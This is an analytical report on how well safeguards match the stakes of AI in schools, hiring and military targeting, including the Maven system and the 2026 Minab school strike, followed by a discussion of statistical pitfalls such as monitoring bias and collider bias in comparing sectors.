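In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of these essays AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by US eighth-graders. Newer detectors can be much better. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best one they tested made almost no errors. A school therefore needs to know how well its own detector works on its students' writing.

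Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations if few students cheat. Suppose a detector flags 1% of honest essays and 85% of AI-written ones, roughly what the company Turnitin claimed for its product in 2023. For 10,000 essays:

| Share written by AI | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 425 | 95 | 18% |
| 1% | 85 | 99 | 54% |

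Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, partly because it could wrongly flag students' work. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.

Universities usually let students appeal, but appeals can be slow and put the burden of proof on the student. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 suspected misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to the broadcaster ABC. The university said those figures were overstated, but that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. It asked some students for their search histories, and one nursing student waited six months to be cleared. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

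Robin Pocornie, a Black student at VU Amsterdam, complained that the university's monitoring software had trouble detecting her face. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found no proof that the software had disadvantaged her, but it ruled that the university had discriminated by handling her complaint carelessly.

AI detectors probably have the worst match between safeguards and stakes of these three tools. A falsely accused student can fail a course or even lose a degree, and the text alone rarely proves who wrote it. Yet the EU's high-risk rules for exam software probably don't cover a detector that checks homework.

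### Chatbots and testing before purchase

Schools rarely ask for strong evidence before they buy software. UNESCO reported in 2023 that only 11% of teachers and administrators surveyed in 17 US states had asked for peer-reviewed evidence before adopting educational technology.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey to practice math with an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version or no chatbot. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems, but on a later exam without chatbots they scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without one. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that the ordinary chatbot helped students learn. The tutoring version gave teacher-written hints instead of full answers, and its users did about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without a chatbot. This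 is unusually good evidence of an effective safeguard.

Schools also have to check whether the vendor can keep the product running. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot from the start-up AllHere, under a contract worth up to $6 million. Three months later the company furloughed most of its staff, and the district took the chatbot offline.

### What benchmarks miss

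Benchmarks usually test a model's answers, but many reported harms to children depend on how people use the product. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* assigned one main cause to each of its 1,331 incidents:

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How organizations deployed or governed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Errors by the model | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

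A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. A test that scores one reply at a time can miss such a case, because a relationship can become harmful even if each message looks acceptable. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The victims had never used the app, so safeguards aimed at users could not have protected them.

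A third case is hard to attribute to a single cause. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The study counts this as a model error. But according to the school, security staff had reviewed and canceled the alert. The principal, apparently unaware of this, reported it to a police officer. Either a more accurate detector or better communication would have prevented the incident.

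The table's shares are provisional because the coders' agreement on causes was 0.67, enough only for tentative conclusions by the study's own standard. About a third of the incidents concern sexual images or exploitation, and these provide little evidence about schools' grading or monitoring software.

### Do few complaints mean little harm?

New York's department told state auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But two complaints in two years can't show that hiring software does little harm. Suppose software wrongly rejects 100,000 people. If 3% see a notice, 1% of those complain, and one complaint in four reaches the right office, the department receives seven or eight complaints. The 3% and the one in four are similar to what the students and auditors found, while the other numbers are invented. Complaints under the law are about missing audits and notices, so even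 a complete count would not measure discrimination.

People who discover bias may find it by luck. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled the first federal case over hiring software. Its software rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. One applicant discovered this by applying again with a more recent birth date and getting an interview.

Researchers can do the same thing on a large scale with résumé-testing experiments. They send employers equally strong fake applications that differ in, for instance, the race they suggest, and compare how often employers respond. In the largest US study, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Employers contacted about 25% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23% of those with distinctively Black names. No single applicant could notice such a gap, and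 reliably detecting it takes about 14,000 applications.

These experiments measure the whole hiring process, so they can't show whether the software or a recruiter caused the gap. Fake applicants also can't easily play pymetrics' games. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least be able to submit test cases to the software itself and see the results. An auditor could then change only the graduation year on a résumé and see whether the score changes. This test would require far fewer applications.

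In schools, surveys can reach students who never complained. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, found in 2024 that 10% of US teenagers said a teacher had wrongly flagged their work as AI-written, including 20% of Black teenagers and 7% of white teenagers. Some of these students may have used AI and denied it, and teachers also accuse students without using detection software. Researchers could compare similar schools with and without detectors to see how many accusations the software adds.

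## How well do safeguards match the stakes in military AI?

Armed forces use AI both for office work and for choosing bombing targets, so the stakes vary more within defense than within any of the other four sectors. There is also less public information about military AI, because the EU's AI Act excludes it and the US federal inventory of AI uses exempts the Pentagon. Most of the evidence comes from US policies, budgets and press reports, many of them about the 2026 war with Iran.

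### From paperwork to autonomous weapons

| Use | Example | A serious error | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics and paperwork | Tracking supplies, classifying documents | Late supplies, a leaked secret | Trials before wider use, staff checks |
| Intelligence analysis | Spotting vehicles in satellite images | Commanders act on false information | Accuracy tests, checks by analysts |
| Target recommendation | Ranking buildings to strike | A strike on civilians | Rules of engagement, legal advice, a commander's approval |
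| Autonomous weapons | A drone that picks and attacks its own target | A strike on civilians that nobody has a chance to stop | All of the above, plus weapons review, senior approval and operational testing |

For logistics, Congress chose a gradual approach. A provision of the 2026 defense act introduces commercial AI in two military exercises, after which the commanders must give Congress an impact assessment, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The Pentagon is also piloting the use of AI to help manage classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

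The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other data to analyze intelligence and recommend targets. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one Army corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Palantir has changed the system since then, and there don't seem to be newer public figures. An analyst can discard a misidentified tank with little harm done, but the same mistake on a target list can kill people.

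### The checks on a weapon

A new US weapon with autonomous functions can face five kinds of checks:

1. **Legal review.** Before the military acquires a weapon, lawyers ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering or could not distinguish soldiers from civilians.
2. **Senior approval.** Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before use.
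3. **Operational testing.** Testers try the weapon in realistic conditions. The directive also requires suitable training and controls that trained operators can readily understand, as Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains.
4. **Rules of engagement.** These orders tell troops when they may use force, and they can be stricter than the law of war.
5. **Investigation and payment.** After a report of civilian harm, the military can investigate and offer the victims money.

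The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, and it exempts some from senior approval. Breaking Defense gives the example of supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles by attacking equipment but not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior approval, though not the legal review, if the military urgently needs a weapon. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was still quiet about its reviews of autonomous weapons nine months after it last updated the directive. So outsiders know the directive requires these reviews, but not how many have taken place or how often officials refused approval.

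Maven doesn't need senior approval as long as a person selects each target, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software directing many weapons could meet this definition, but that the military still applies it mainly to drones and missiles. CSIS wants the directive to cover the software as well.

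Under the current definition, software counts as advisory even if people approve nearly everything it suggests. Small Wars Journal cites a New Yorker report that a Maven user needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. A drone that chooses its own target may strike once, while Maven can influence thousands of strikes. Advisory software may therefore be more dangerous in total, even though it faces lighter requirements.

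Congress may close this gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's 2027 defense bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Several US rules on military AI are changing at once. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews of it. The deadline passed on September 3, but the latest public version still appears to be the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023).

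The memorandum also rescinded a 2024 Biden memorandum and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless it was rigorously tested and overseen by trained people. Trump ordered a replacement policy within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120, so the new rules could be strict. But his memorandum also calls for faster adoption, and part of the new policy will be in a classified annex. Senator Ruben Gallego's office published a letter warning that a rushed revision could shorten testing and weaken existing safeguards.

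Under the memorandum, commanders remain accountable for a limited set of obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. It doesn't mention accountability for killing civilians abroad, though the law of war covers that. Its definition of AI incident response concerns malfunctions, attacks on AI systems and lost data, so a strike might not count as an AI incident if the software worked as designed but used an outdated map.

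The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a congressional vote. A Senate committee's draft would put the phrase into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would make the phrase harder to remove, but not necessarily clearer. Congress had not passed the bill when Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* appeared on October 22.

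Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is a low standard, because someone who approves a target in five seconds would meet it.

### What outsiders can measure

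| Indicator | What is public | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its operational testing office from 94 people to 46 | Each military service also runs its own tests |
| GAO audits | A 2022 report found 685 projects in the Pentagon's first AI inventory | The inventory excluded classified projects |
| Inspector general | A 2022 evaluation of Maven | It covered contract management, not accuracy |
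| Civilian-harm reports | The Pentagon counted 23 civilians killed in 2020; the monitoring group Airwars counted at least 102 | Neither count shows whether AI played a part |
| Rejected recommendations | No credible figure for Maven | Without the error rate, the right number of rejections is unknown |

The staffing cut matters more because the Pentagon plans to use far more autonomy. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and integrates drones, started in late 2025 with $225 million. According to CSIS, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it for 2027, or 240 times as much. The requested money may not all be spent, and the testing office oversees all kinds of weapons. Still, central oversight shrank by half shortly before the planned growth. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, with several near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo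 sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Maven and the Minab school

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, Newsweek reported in November in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

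That morning, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Other counts range from about 150 to 180. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall separated them by 2016. The school had its own website.

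A preliminary US military finding pointed to outdated targeting data, according to a New York Times report that Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* summarizes. Accounts differ on how far AI was responsible:

- Sources told Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people were at fault.
- Bloomberg reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review found old imagery, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to Trump, summarizes the report, though its headline singles out only one of these causes.
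- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.
- Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Someone may have failed to update a record, Maven may have passed on the outdated information, and people may have trusted the result because the system usually worked. The writer Kevin Baker argues similarly in The Guardian that people neglected the database, and that others built a system fast enough to make that neglect deadly.

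The public still doesn't know whether Maven recommended the school, who approved the strike, whether that person could see how old the data was, or whether anyone looked at a recent image. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

### How much time was there for review?

A pace of 1,000 targets a day sounds too fast for careful checking, and critics told a Washington hearing in September that AI targeting may outrun human verification, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. But the pace alone doesn't determine the review time. If reviewers work in shifts around the clock, with one person on each target, then

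average review time = (reviewers on duty × 24 hours) / targets first reviewed that day.

The numbers of reviewers here are invented:

| Reviewers on duty | Targets first reviewed that day | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 5 | 1,000 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 1,000 | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 200 | 2.4 hours |

The last row assumes that planners had vetted 800 of the targets before the war. Militaries usually prepare lists of fixed targets in advance, so many of the buildings struck on the first day may have had months of review. If three people have to check each target separately, the times fall by two-thirds.

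The Army has described a much faster goal. In 2024 CSET, the Georgetown think tank, reported that a corps using Maven wanted to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Its targeting team had about 20 people. If each person handled one decision at a time, they would have about 72 seconds for each.

More time alone might not have saved the school. A reviewer who spent an hour rereading a file that predated the wall would still have seen part of a naval base. A recent satellite image or a search for nearby schools might have exposed the error in minutes. A second check adds little if it relies on the same information as the first, as when a police lineup follows a face recognition match.

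Faster targeting can also increase the total number of errors, even when AI makes each strike more accurate. Suppose AI cuts the share of wrongly chosen targets from 2% to 1% but lets a military strike 1,000 targets a day instead of 300. The number of wrongly chosen targets would rise from six to ten a day.

### Redress for civilians

Families of people killed in a US strike have few ways to seek compensation. American courts rarely hear claims over combat, and US law on foreign claims excludes combat damage. The military can make voluntary payments without admitting fault. Congress authorized up to $3 million for such payments in 2020. The Pentagon paid none of it that year, although it acknowledged civilian deaths.

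The military can admit an error quickly. On August 29, 2021, a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul. The Pentagon first defended the strike but called it a mistake 19 days later, after journalists had investigated. It also promised payments.

After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that the military was still investigating, and its regional command declined to comment on whether AI had a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although an official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit, the Inquirer reported. By then, Airwars had published the names and ages of victims it had identified from open sources. CNN found that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike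 (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

### The case that strict control already exists

Military officers have duties that recruiters and hospital managers don't. The law of war forbids them to attack civilians deliberately or to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and it requires them to take feasible precautions to verify targets. Lawyers advise them, rules of engagement restrict them further, and a court-martial can imprison those who break the law. A defense official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop and responsible (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

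On this view, AI changes the tools but not the responsibility, so the military needs few AI-specific safeguards. Minab offers some support for this, because if the cause was an old record, the remedy is to keep target records up to date, which would be just as necessary without AI.

The weakness of this argument is that the law generally judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander who trusts a wrong recommendation in good faith may have committed no crime, and the same may be true of the analyst who relied on the database and the engineer who built the software. Legal responsibility can therefore deter recklessness without preventing mistakes, and it works only if someone investigates. Experts told RTÉ that the outcome of the Minab investigation would be a strong sign of how committed the US military is to accountability.

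### Strong safeguards or weak ones?

The missing data fit two explanations. The military may have strict checks that it keeps secret so that enemies can't exploit them, for example by learning how US forces verify a target and hiding weapons accordingly. Or the checks may be weak and escape criticism because they are secret.

Secrecy alone is only slight evidence that a military's safeguards are weak. Suppose 90% of militaries with strong safeguards would keep their target reviews secret, and 95% of those with weak ones would. Someone who put the chance of weak safeguards at 50% should raise it only to about 51% after learning that the reviews are secret.

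Withholding information is stronger evidence of weak safeguards when an enemy could barely use that information. Iran already knows where the school stood and what hit it. A summary of the mistake might still reveal something about sources, but the Pentagon could remove those details. If militaries with weak safeguards were twice as likely to withhold such a summary, the same person should raise their estimate that the safeguards are weak from 50% to 67%. Cuts to testing and civilian-protection staff are further evidence of weakness. Safeguards against civilian harm therefore seem more likely to be weak than not. The evidence is much less informative about the testing of autonomous weapons, where there is no comparable public failure.

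Auditors with security clearances could find out much more:

| Evidence | If safeguards are strong | If they are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of approved targets | Recent images and a record of each check | Old images and generic entries |
| Rejected recommendations | Operators reject most of the wrong ones | Operators approve nearly everything |
| Known errors planted in exercises | Reviewers catch most of them | Most get through |
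| Senior reviews of autonomous weapons | Officials refuse some or demand changes | Few reviews, or routine approvals and waivers |
| Reports of civilian harm | Findings come promptly and explain differences from outside counts | Investigations stall or ignore outside evidence |

Some of these records may not exist yet. The HALO Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, would require detailed records of how the military selected targets, according to Gizmodo. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a program for reporting military AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If the program counted only malfunctions as incidents, it could miss a case like Minab, where the software may have worked as designed.

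## What can make a comparison between sectors misleading?

Even if every sector reported its AI incidents, a comparison could still rank them incorrectly. A sector's recorded harm depends partly on how hard people look for harm, what protection people already have and who must publish what. Better study designs can remove some of these errors, but each relies on an assumption that may be wrong.

### More monitoring finds more harm

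Medicine has this problem with blood clots, which doctors can miss unless they scan for them. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a systematic review, found recorded clots in 5.5% of patients where doctors looked only when they suspected one. The figure was 15.1% in a study that scanned every patient on day seven and 20.7% in one that scanned them twice a week. The patients in these studies differed, but the scanning probably explains much of the gap. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a study of trauma patients in which doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots that weekly scans found.

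The same problem can reverse a comparison between two sectors that use AI. These figures are invented:

| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True harms | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share recorded | 80% | 10% |
| Recorded harms | 800 | 400 |

Sector A causes a quarter as much harm as Sector B but has twice as much recorded harm, because its harms are eight times as likely to be recorded. Dividing by the number of decisions doesn't correct this, because both sectors make a million. The less harmful sector looks worse whenever its advantage in recording (here a factor of eight) is larger than the gap in true harm (a factor of four).

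Some incident records have large gaps. The AI Incident Database had no self-driving car incident in 54% of the months that Abraham and colleagues compared, although companies in California reported at least one collision in each of those months.

Researchers could correct for this by having experts re-examine 10,000 randomly chosen decisions in each sector. If the experts recognized every harm, they would find about ten in sector A and 40 in sector B, enough of a difference to rank the sectors correctly. Comparing only harms that are hard to miss, such as deaths, would take less work.

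Monitoring can also reduce harm over time. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites evidence that hospitals with better audits record more infections. But two of the studies it covers found that infections became slightly less common with each year of monitoring. A sector that has just begun to monitor its AI may therefore seem to be getting worse while it is improving.

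### Good safeguards hide the stakes

An analyst who ranks systems by the harm they do now will underrate those with good safeguards, as in the earlier example of the second radiologist. This can make a good match look like a bad one:

| | Harm without safeguards | Share averted | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| System Y | 200 | 50% | 100 |

System X has higher stakes and stronger safeguards than System Y. But someone who saw only the last column would think Y was twice as dangerous and might want to move protection from X to Y.

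In anesthesia, for example, the Closed Claims Project used pooled malpractice claims to develop better practices, which helped reduce deaths sharply, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Today's low death rate is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous anesthesia would be without those practices.

In principle, dividing the remaining harm by the share that gets past the safeguards gives the stakes. For system X, 50 / 0.05 = 1,000. But the result is very sensitive to the estimate of effectiveness. If the safeguards avert 90% of the harm instead of 95%, the stakes are only 500. Direct evidence is better, such as tests of the software on its own or a log of the errors that reviewers caught.

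### Scandals bring new safeguards

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Uber immediately suspended all its self-driving operations, and regulators in several states investigated, as Abraham and colleagues describe. Public agencies also come under pressure after failures or outside criticism. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) includes the case of SyRI, a Dutch welfare fraud detection system that civil rights groups went to court to stop.

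A sector with recent scandals may therefore have both a lot of recorded harm and many new safeguards. Those safeguards may follow publicity more than stakes, even though they seem to match the harm. Publicity depends on what outsiders can find out. When Spain's interior ministry declined requests to audit VioGén, which rates the risk of further domestic violence, the Eticas Foundation worked with victims to audit it from outside. An outside audit of a classified targeting system would be much harder.

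Safeguards introduced after a scandal can also look more effective than they are, because scandals tend to follow unusually bad years. Suppose an agency that averages four wrongful decisions a year makes eight in one year. It introduces a new check, and the next year the number returns to four. The agency may credit the check, but the number would probably have fallen anyway. To avoid this error, researchers need several years of data from before the scandal, and ideally a comparison with agencies that had an equally bad year but changed nothing.

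### Agencies choose their own risk labels

The federal inventory shows that agencies sometimes remove the high-impact label from their own systems. This can improve their record without adding any safeguards. An agency with full safeguards on ten of its 20 high-impact uses scores 50%. If it removes the label from eight of the other ten, it scores 83% (ten of 12).

Having outsiders label a random sample of all the agency's systems, as suggested earlier, would avoid this error.

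### Older institutions also protect people

A study that counts only AI-specific rules will underrate the protection in sectors with strong older institutions, especially justice and health. Defendants can appeal and injured patients can sue, whether or not AI contributed to the decision.

Lawsuits may even replace some regulation. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied types of medical devices that the FDA moved to a lower risk class. When devices moved from class II to class I, their makers faced lighter rules but lost a legal defense against injury claims. Rogers estimates that hospitalizations linked to these devices then fell by 61% to 71% relative to comparison devices. The estimated improvement was greater among large companies, which can less easily use bankruptcy to escape damages.

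A study should therefore score older protections separately in every sector. It should also check whether they work against AI errors, since a judge who doesn't know about a face recognition search can't question the match.

### People also make mistakes

Many AI systems do work that people would otherwise do, and people err at different rates in different sectors. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a review in which 28% of autopsies of intensive care patients revealed at least one misdiagnosis. The rate among all patients may be lower, because doctors are more likely to request an autopsy when they are unsure why a patient died.

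Two invented systems show how this affects a comparison:

| | Errors by people alone | Errors with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software | 8% | 5% | 3 points fewer |
| Court software | 1% | 3% | 2 points more |

The hospital software has the higher error rate, but it prevents mistakes while the court software adds them. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents.

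That is the right measure for deciding whether to use AI. The hospital's 5% still matters for deciding how much protection people need, because another check might catch some of those errors too. A study should report both figures. The best source is a trial that randomly assigns cases to people working with or without AI, as the Swedish breast screening trial did.

### Public and private bodies disclose differently

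US federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI, while private employers and hospitals mostly don't. Companies also differ in how much they disclose. *The Agent Incident Registry* warns that its counts make vendors with mature disclosure programs more visible, and that people seldom report safeguards that worked. Studies of stock market filings miss companies that aren't publicly traded. OpenAI was not in Allmendinger and colleagues' sample, although they link it to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

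New laws will not close this gap soon. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's law on frontier AI and, from 2027, New York's require reports from only a few developers and only about very serious events. Neither law requires anyone to make those reports public.

Openness can also create a false match between safeguards and stakes. Open organizations publish both their incidents and their safety tests, while secretive ones publish neither. Organizations with more recorded harm would then seem to have more safeguards, even if harm and safeguards were unrelated. Researchers can reduce this error by comparing public bodies with each other, such as veterans' hospitals with federal prisons, and private ones with each other. They can also use sources that the organizations don't control, such as court records.

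### Why controlling for recorded incidents can add bias

Researchers often try to remove such errors by controlling for a variable, which means comparing only cases where it has the same value. This helps with some variables and does damage with others. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, explain the difference with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Applied to AI safeguards, the main patterns are:

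| Type of variable | Example | Control for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder, a common cause | reported safeguards ← **openness** → recorded harm | Yes |
| Mediator, a step in between | safeguard → **errors caught** → harm | Not when estimating the safeguard's total effect |
| Collider, a common effect | harm → **recorded incidents** ← monitoring | Usually not |

Controlling for a collider, a variable that two others both affect, can make those two look related when they aren't. In a hypothetical set of 400 AI systems, half are harmful and half are mild, and organizations closely monitor half of each group, so monitoring is unrelated to harm. The chance that a system has an incident on record is 90% if it is harmful and closely monitored, 50% if only one of these is true, and 10% if neither is.

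| Share of systems that are harmful | Closely monitored | Barely monitored |
|---|---|---|
| All systems | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Systems with a recorded incident | 90 of 140 (64%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| Systems without one | 10 of 60 (17%) | 50 of 140 (36%) |

Suppose monitoring makes no difference to how safe systems are overall. A researcher who controlled for recorded incidents would still find that closely monitored systems were safer, both among systems with recorded incidents and among those without. This happens partly because a barely monitored system rarely gets an incident on record unless it is harmful.

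COVID-19 research had this problem. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) discusses data from a symptom-tracking app. Users who took ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely as others to report a probable infection. Among users who had been tested for the virus, the drugs instead seemed mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues say the simplest explanation is that the two samples contained different kinds of people.

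An incident database includes only systems with recorded incidents. Because a system's stakes and safeguards can both affect whether it has a recorded incident, studying only these systems can distort the relationship between the two (collider bias). A study of whether safeguards match the stakes should instead start from a list of systems that includes those with no known incidents.

Incidents that happened before a safeguard was adopted are harder to handle because they can be both a confounder and a collider. Dangerous systems have more incidents, and incidents prompt new safeguards, so there is reason to control for past incidents. But if organizations that monitor closely also adopt more safeguards, controlling for past incidents brings back the error in the table. Cinelli and colleagues describe a similar case as "damned if you do, damned if you don't." Here, researchers could avoid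 the problem by also measuring monitoring directly and controlling for it.

### Comparing like with like

Comparing systems within one sector removes many of these differences, because the systems share laws, courts and often reporting rules. The Department of Veterans Affairs, with its 94 deployed high-impact uses, would be a good place to start. Researchers could grade each use by how much harm a wrong output would do, then check whether the more dangerous uses are better tested and monitored.

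If the study also uses recorded harm, its comparison relies on staff noticing errors equally well in all the systems. They may not do so even within one hospital. Staff often discover a missed fracture when the patient returns in pain, but they may never notice a risk score that is slightly too low.

Researchers could also follow one technology through several sectors. Police use face recognition to look for suspects, border officers use it to check travelers' identities, and some exam programs use it to confirm who is taking a test. Researchers could run the same photos through each system and compare the safeguards around each one. This would show whether people get more protection where a false match can lead to jail than where it delays an exam.

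A comparison between sectors can be misleading if their systems differ technically and researchers can't measure the differences. Matching a traveler's face to one passport photo is much less error-prone than searching millions of photos for a suspect. A study comparing them would have to test each system with the settings and number of photos that its users choose.

### Before and after a rule starts

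When a rule starts in one place but not in another, researchers can compare how much each place changed. The EU's rules for high-risk hiring software start in December 2027, and their postponement gives researchers about a year to collect data beforehand. They could send matched fake applications from older and younger people to employers in the EU and Britain, then repeat the experiment once the rules apply. The results might look like this (invented figures):

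| Gap in employer responses between younger and older applicants | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10 points | 4 points | −6 |
| Britain | 10 points | 9 points | −1 |

The estimated effect of the rules is the difference between the changes, or 5 percentage points. If employers respond to about a quarter of applications, a study would need roughly 36,000 applications to reliably detect an effect of that size. The largest US study sent more than twice that many. Detecting a 2-point effect would take well over 200,000 applications.

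The key assumption is that the gap would have changed equally in both places without the rules. It could fail if British employers buy software that vendors have redesigned for the EU, or if European employers improve their systems before the deadline. The exemption for existing software could also keep the effect small at first.

Rules can also change who uses AI. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided hiring software after the city's audit law began, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. If the employers with the worst software dropped it, the software still in use would look fairer without anyone having improved it. The experiment should therefore cover all employers, whether or not they still use AI.

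Researchers already use this method to study AI laws. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) examines whether US candidates used less AI-generated content after their state regulated it. It compares them with earlier candidates in the same state and with candidates elsewhere in the same year.

A gradual rollout is also useful, because places that are still waiting can serve as controls. *Heterogeneous causal effects of neighborhood policing in New York City* (2020) compared areas where the city's police adopted a new approach at different times. It found fewer discretionary arrests in some areas but little effect on crime. A police force could study limits on face recognition in the same way, by introducing them district by district.

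Changes in reporting can make even a careful before-and-after study misleading. Rogers compared the reclassified devices with three sets of controls, including devices that the FDA reclassified later. But the economist Matthew Fiedler, responding to an earlier version of the study in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, points out that the FDA's database of injuries and malfunctions was changing at the same time. It added reports from hospitals and other users in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996. Many of the moves from class II to class I came in the same period. With so few early reports, the reclassified devices and the controls could look alike before reclassification even if their true injury rates differed.

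Rogers replies that another group of devices moved to class I in 2015 with no change in recorded safety. Their makers had no legal defense to lose, so this result fits the theory that liability made the earlier devices safer. It is also evidence that moving to class I doesn't by itself reduce reporting. But the result doesn't resolve Fiedler's objection, because by 2015 the database had included all these sources for almost 20 years. The fall in injuries after the earlier moves may be real, but its size is uncertain.

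### Just above and below a threshold

Canada's scoring system seems ideal for comparing projects just above and just below a cutoff. A federal project that scores 25% is at Level I, while one that scores 26% is at Level II and needs a published expert review. The two projects have almost the same stakes, so if projects just above the cutoff later do less harm, the review and the other Level II requirements are a likely reason.

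This works only if departments can't choose which side of the line they fall on, and in Canada they probably can. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes how departments fill in the questionnaire themselves while the website calculates the score. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), which examines the assessment of a system that sorts visa applications, reports that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a detailed explanation. The Government of Canada also tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, so a department can lower its score by knowing less about its system.

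Outside checks of a project's risk level are not required where they would matter most. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to begin by confirming the project's level. But only projects at Level II or above need a reviewer, so nobody has to check the level of a project that scored 25%, just below the Level II cutoff.

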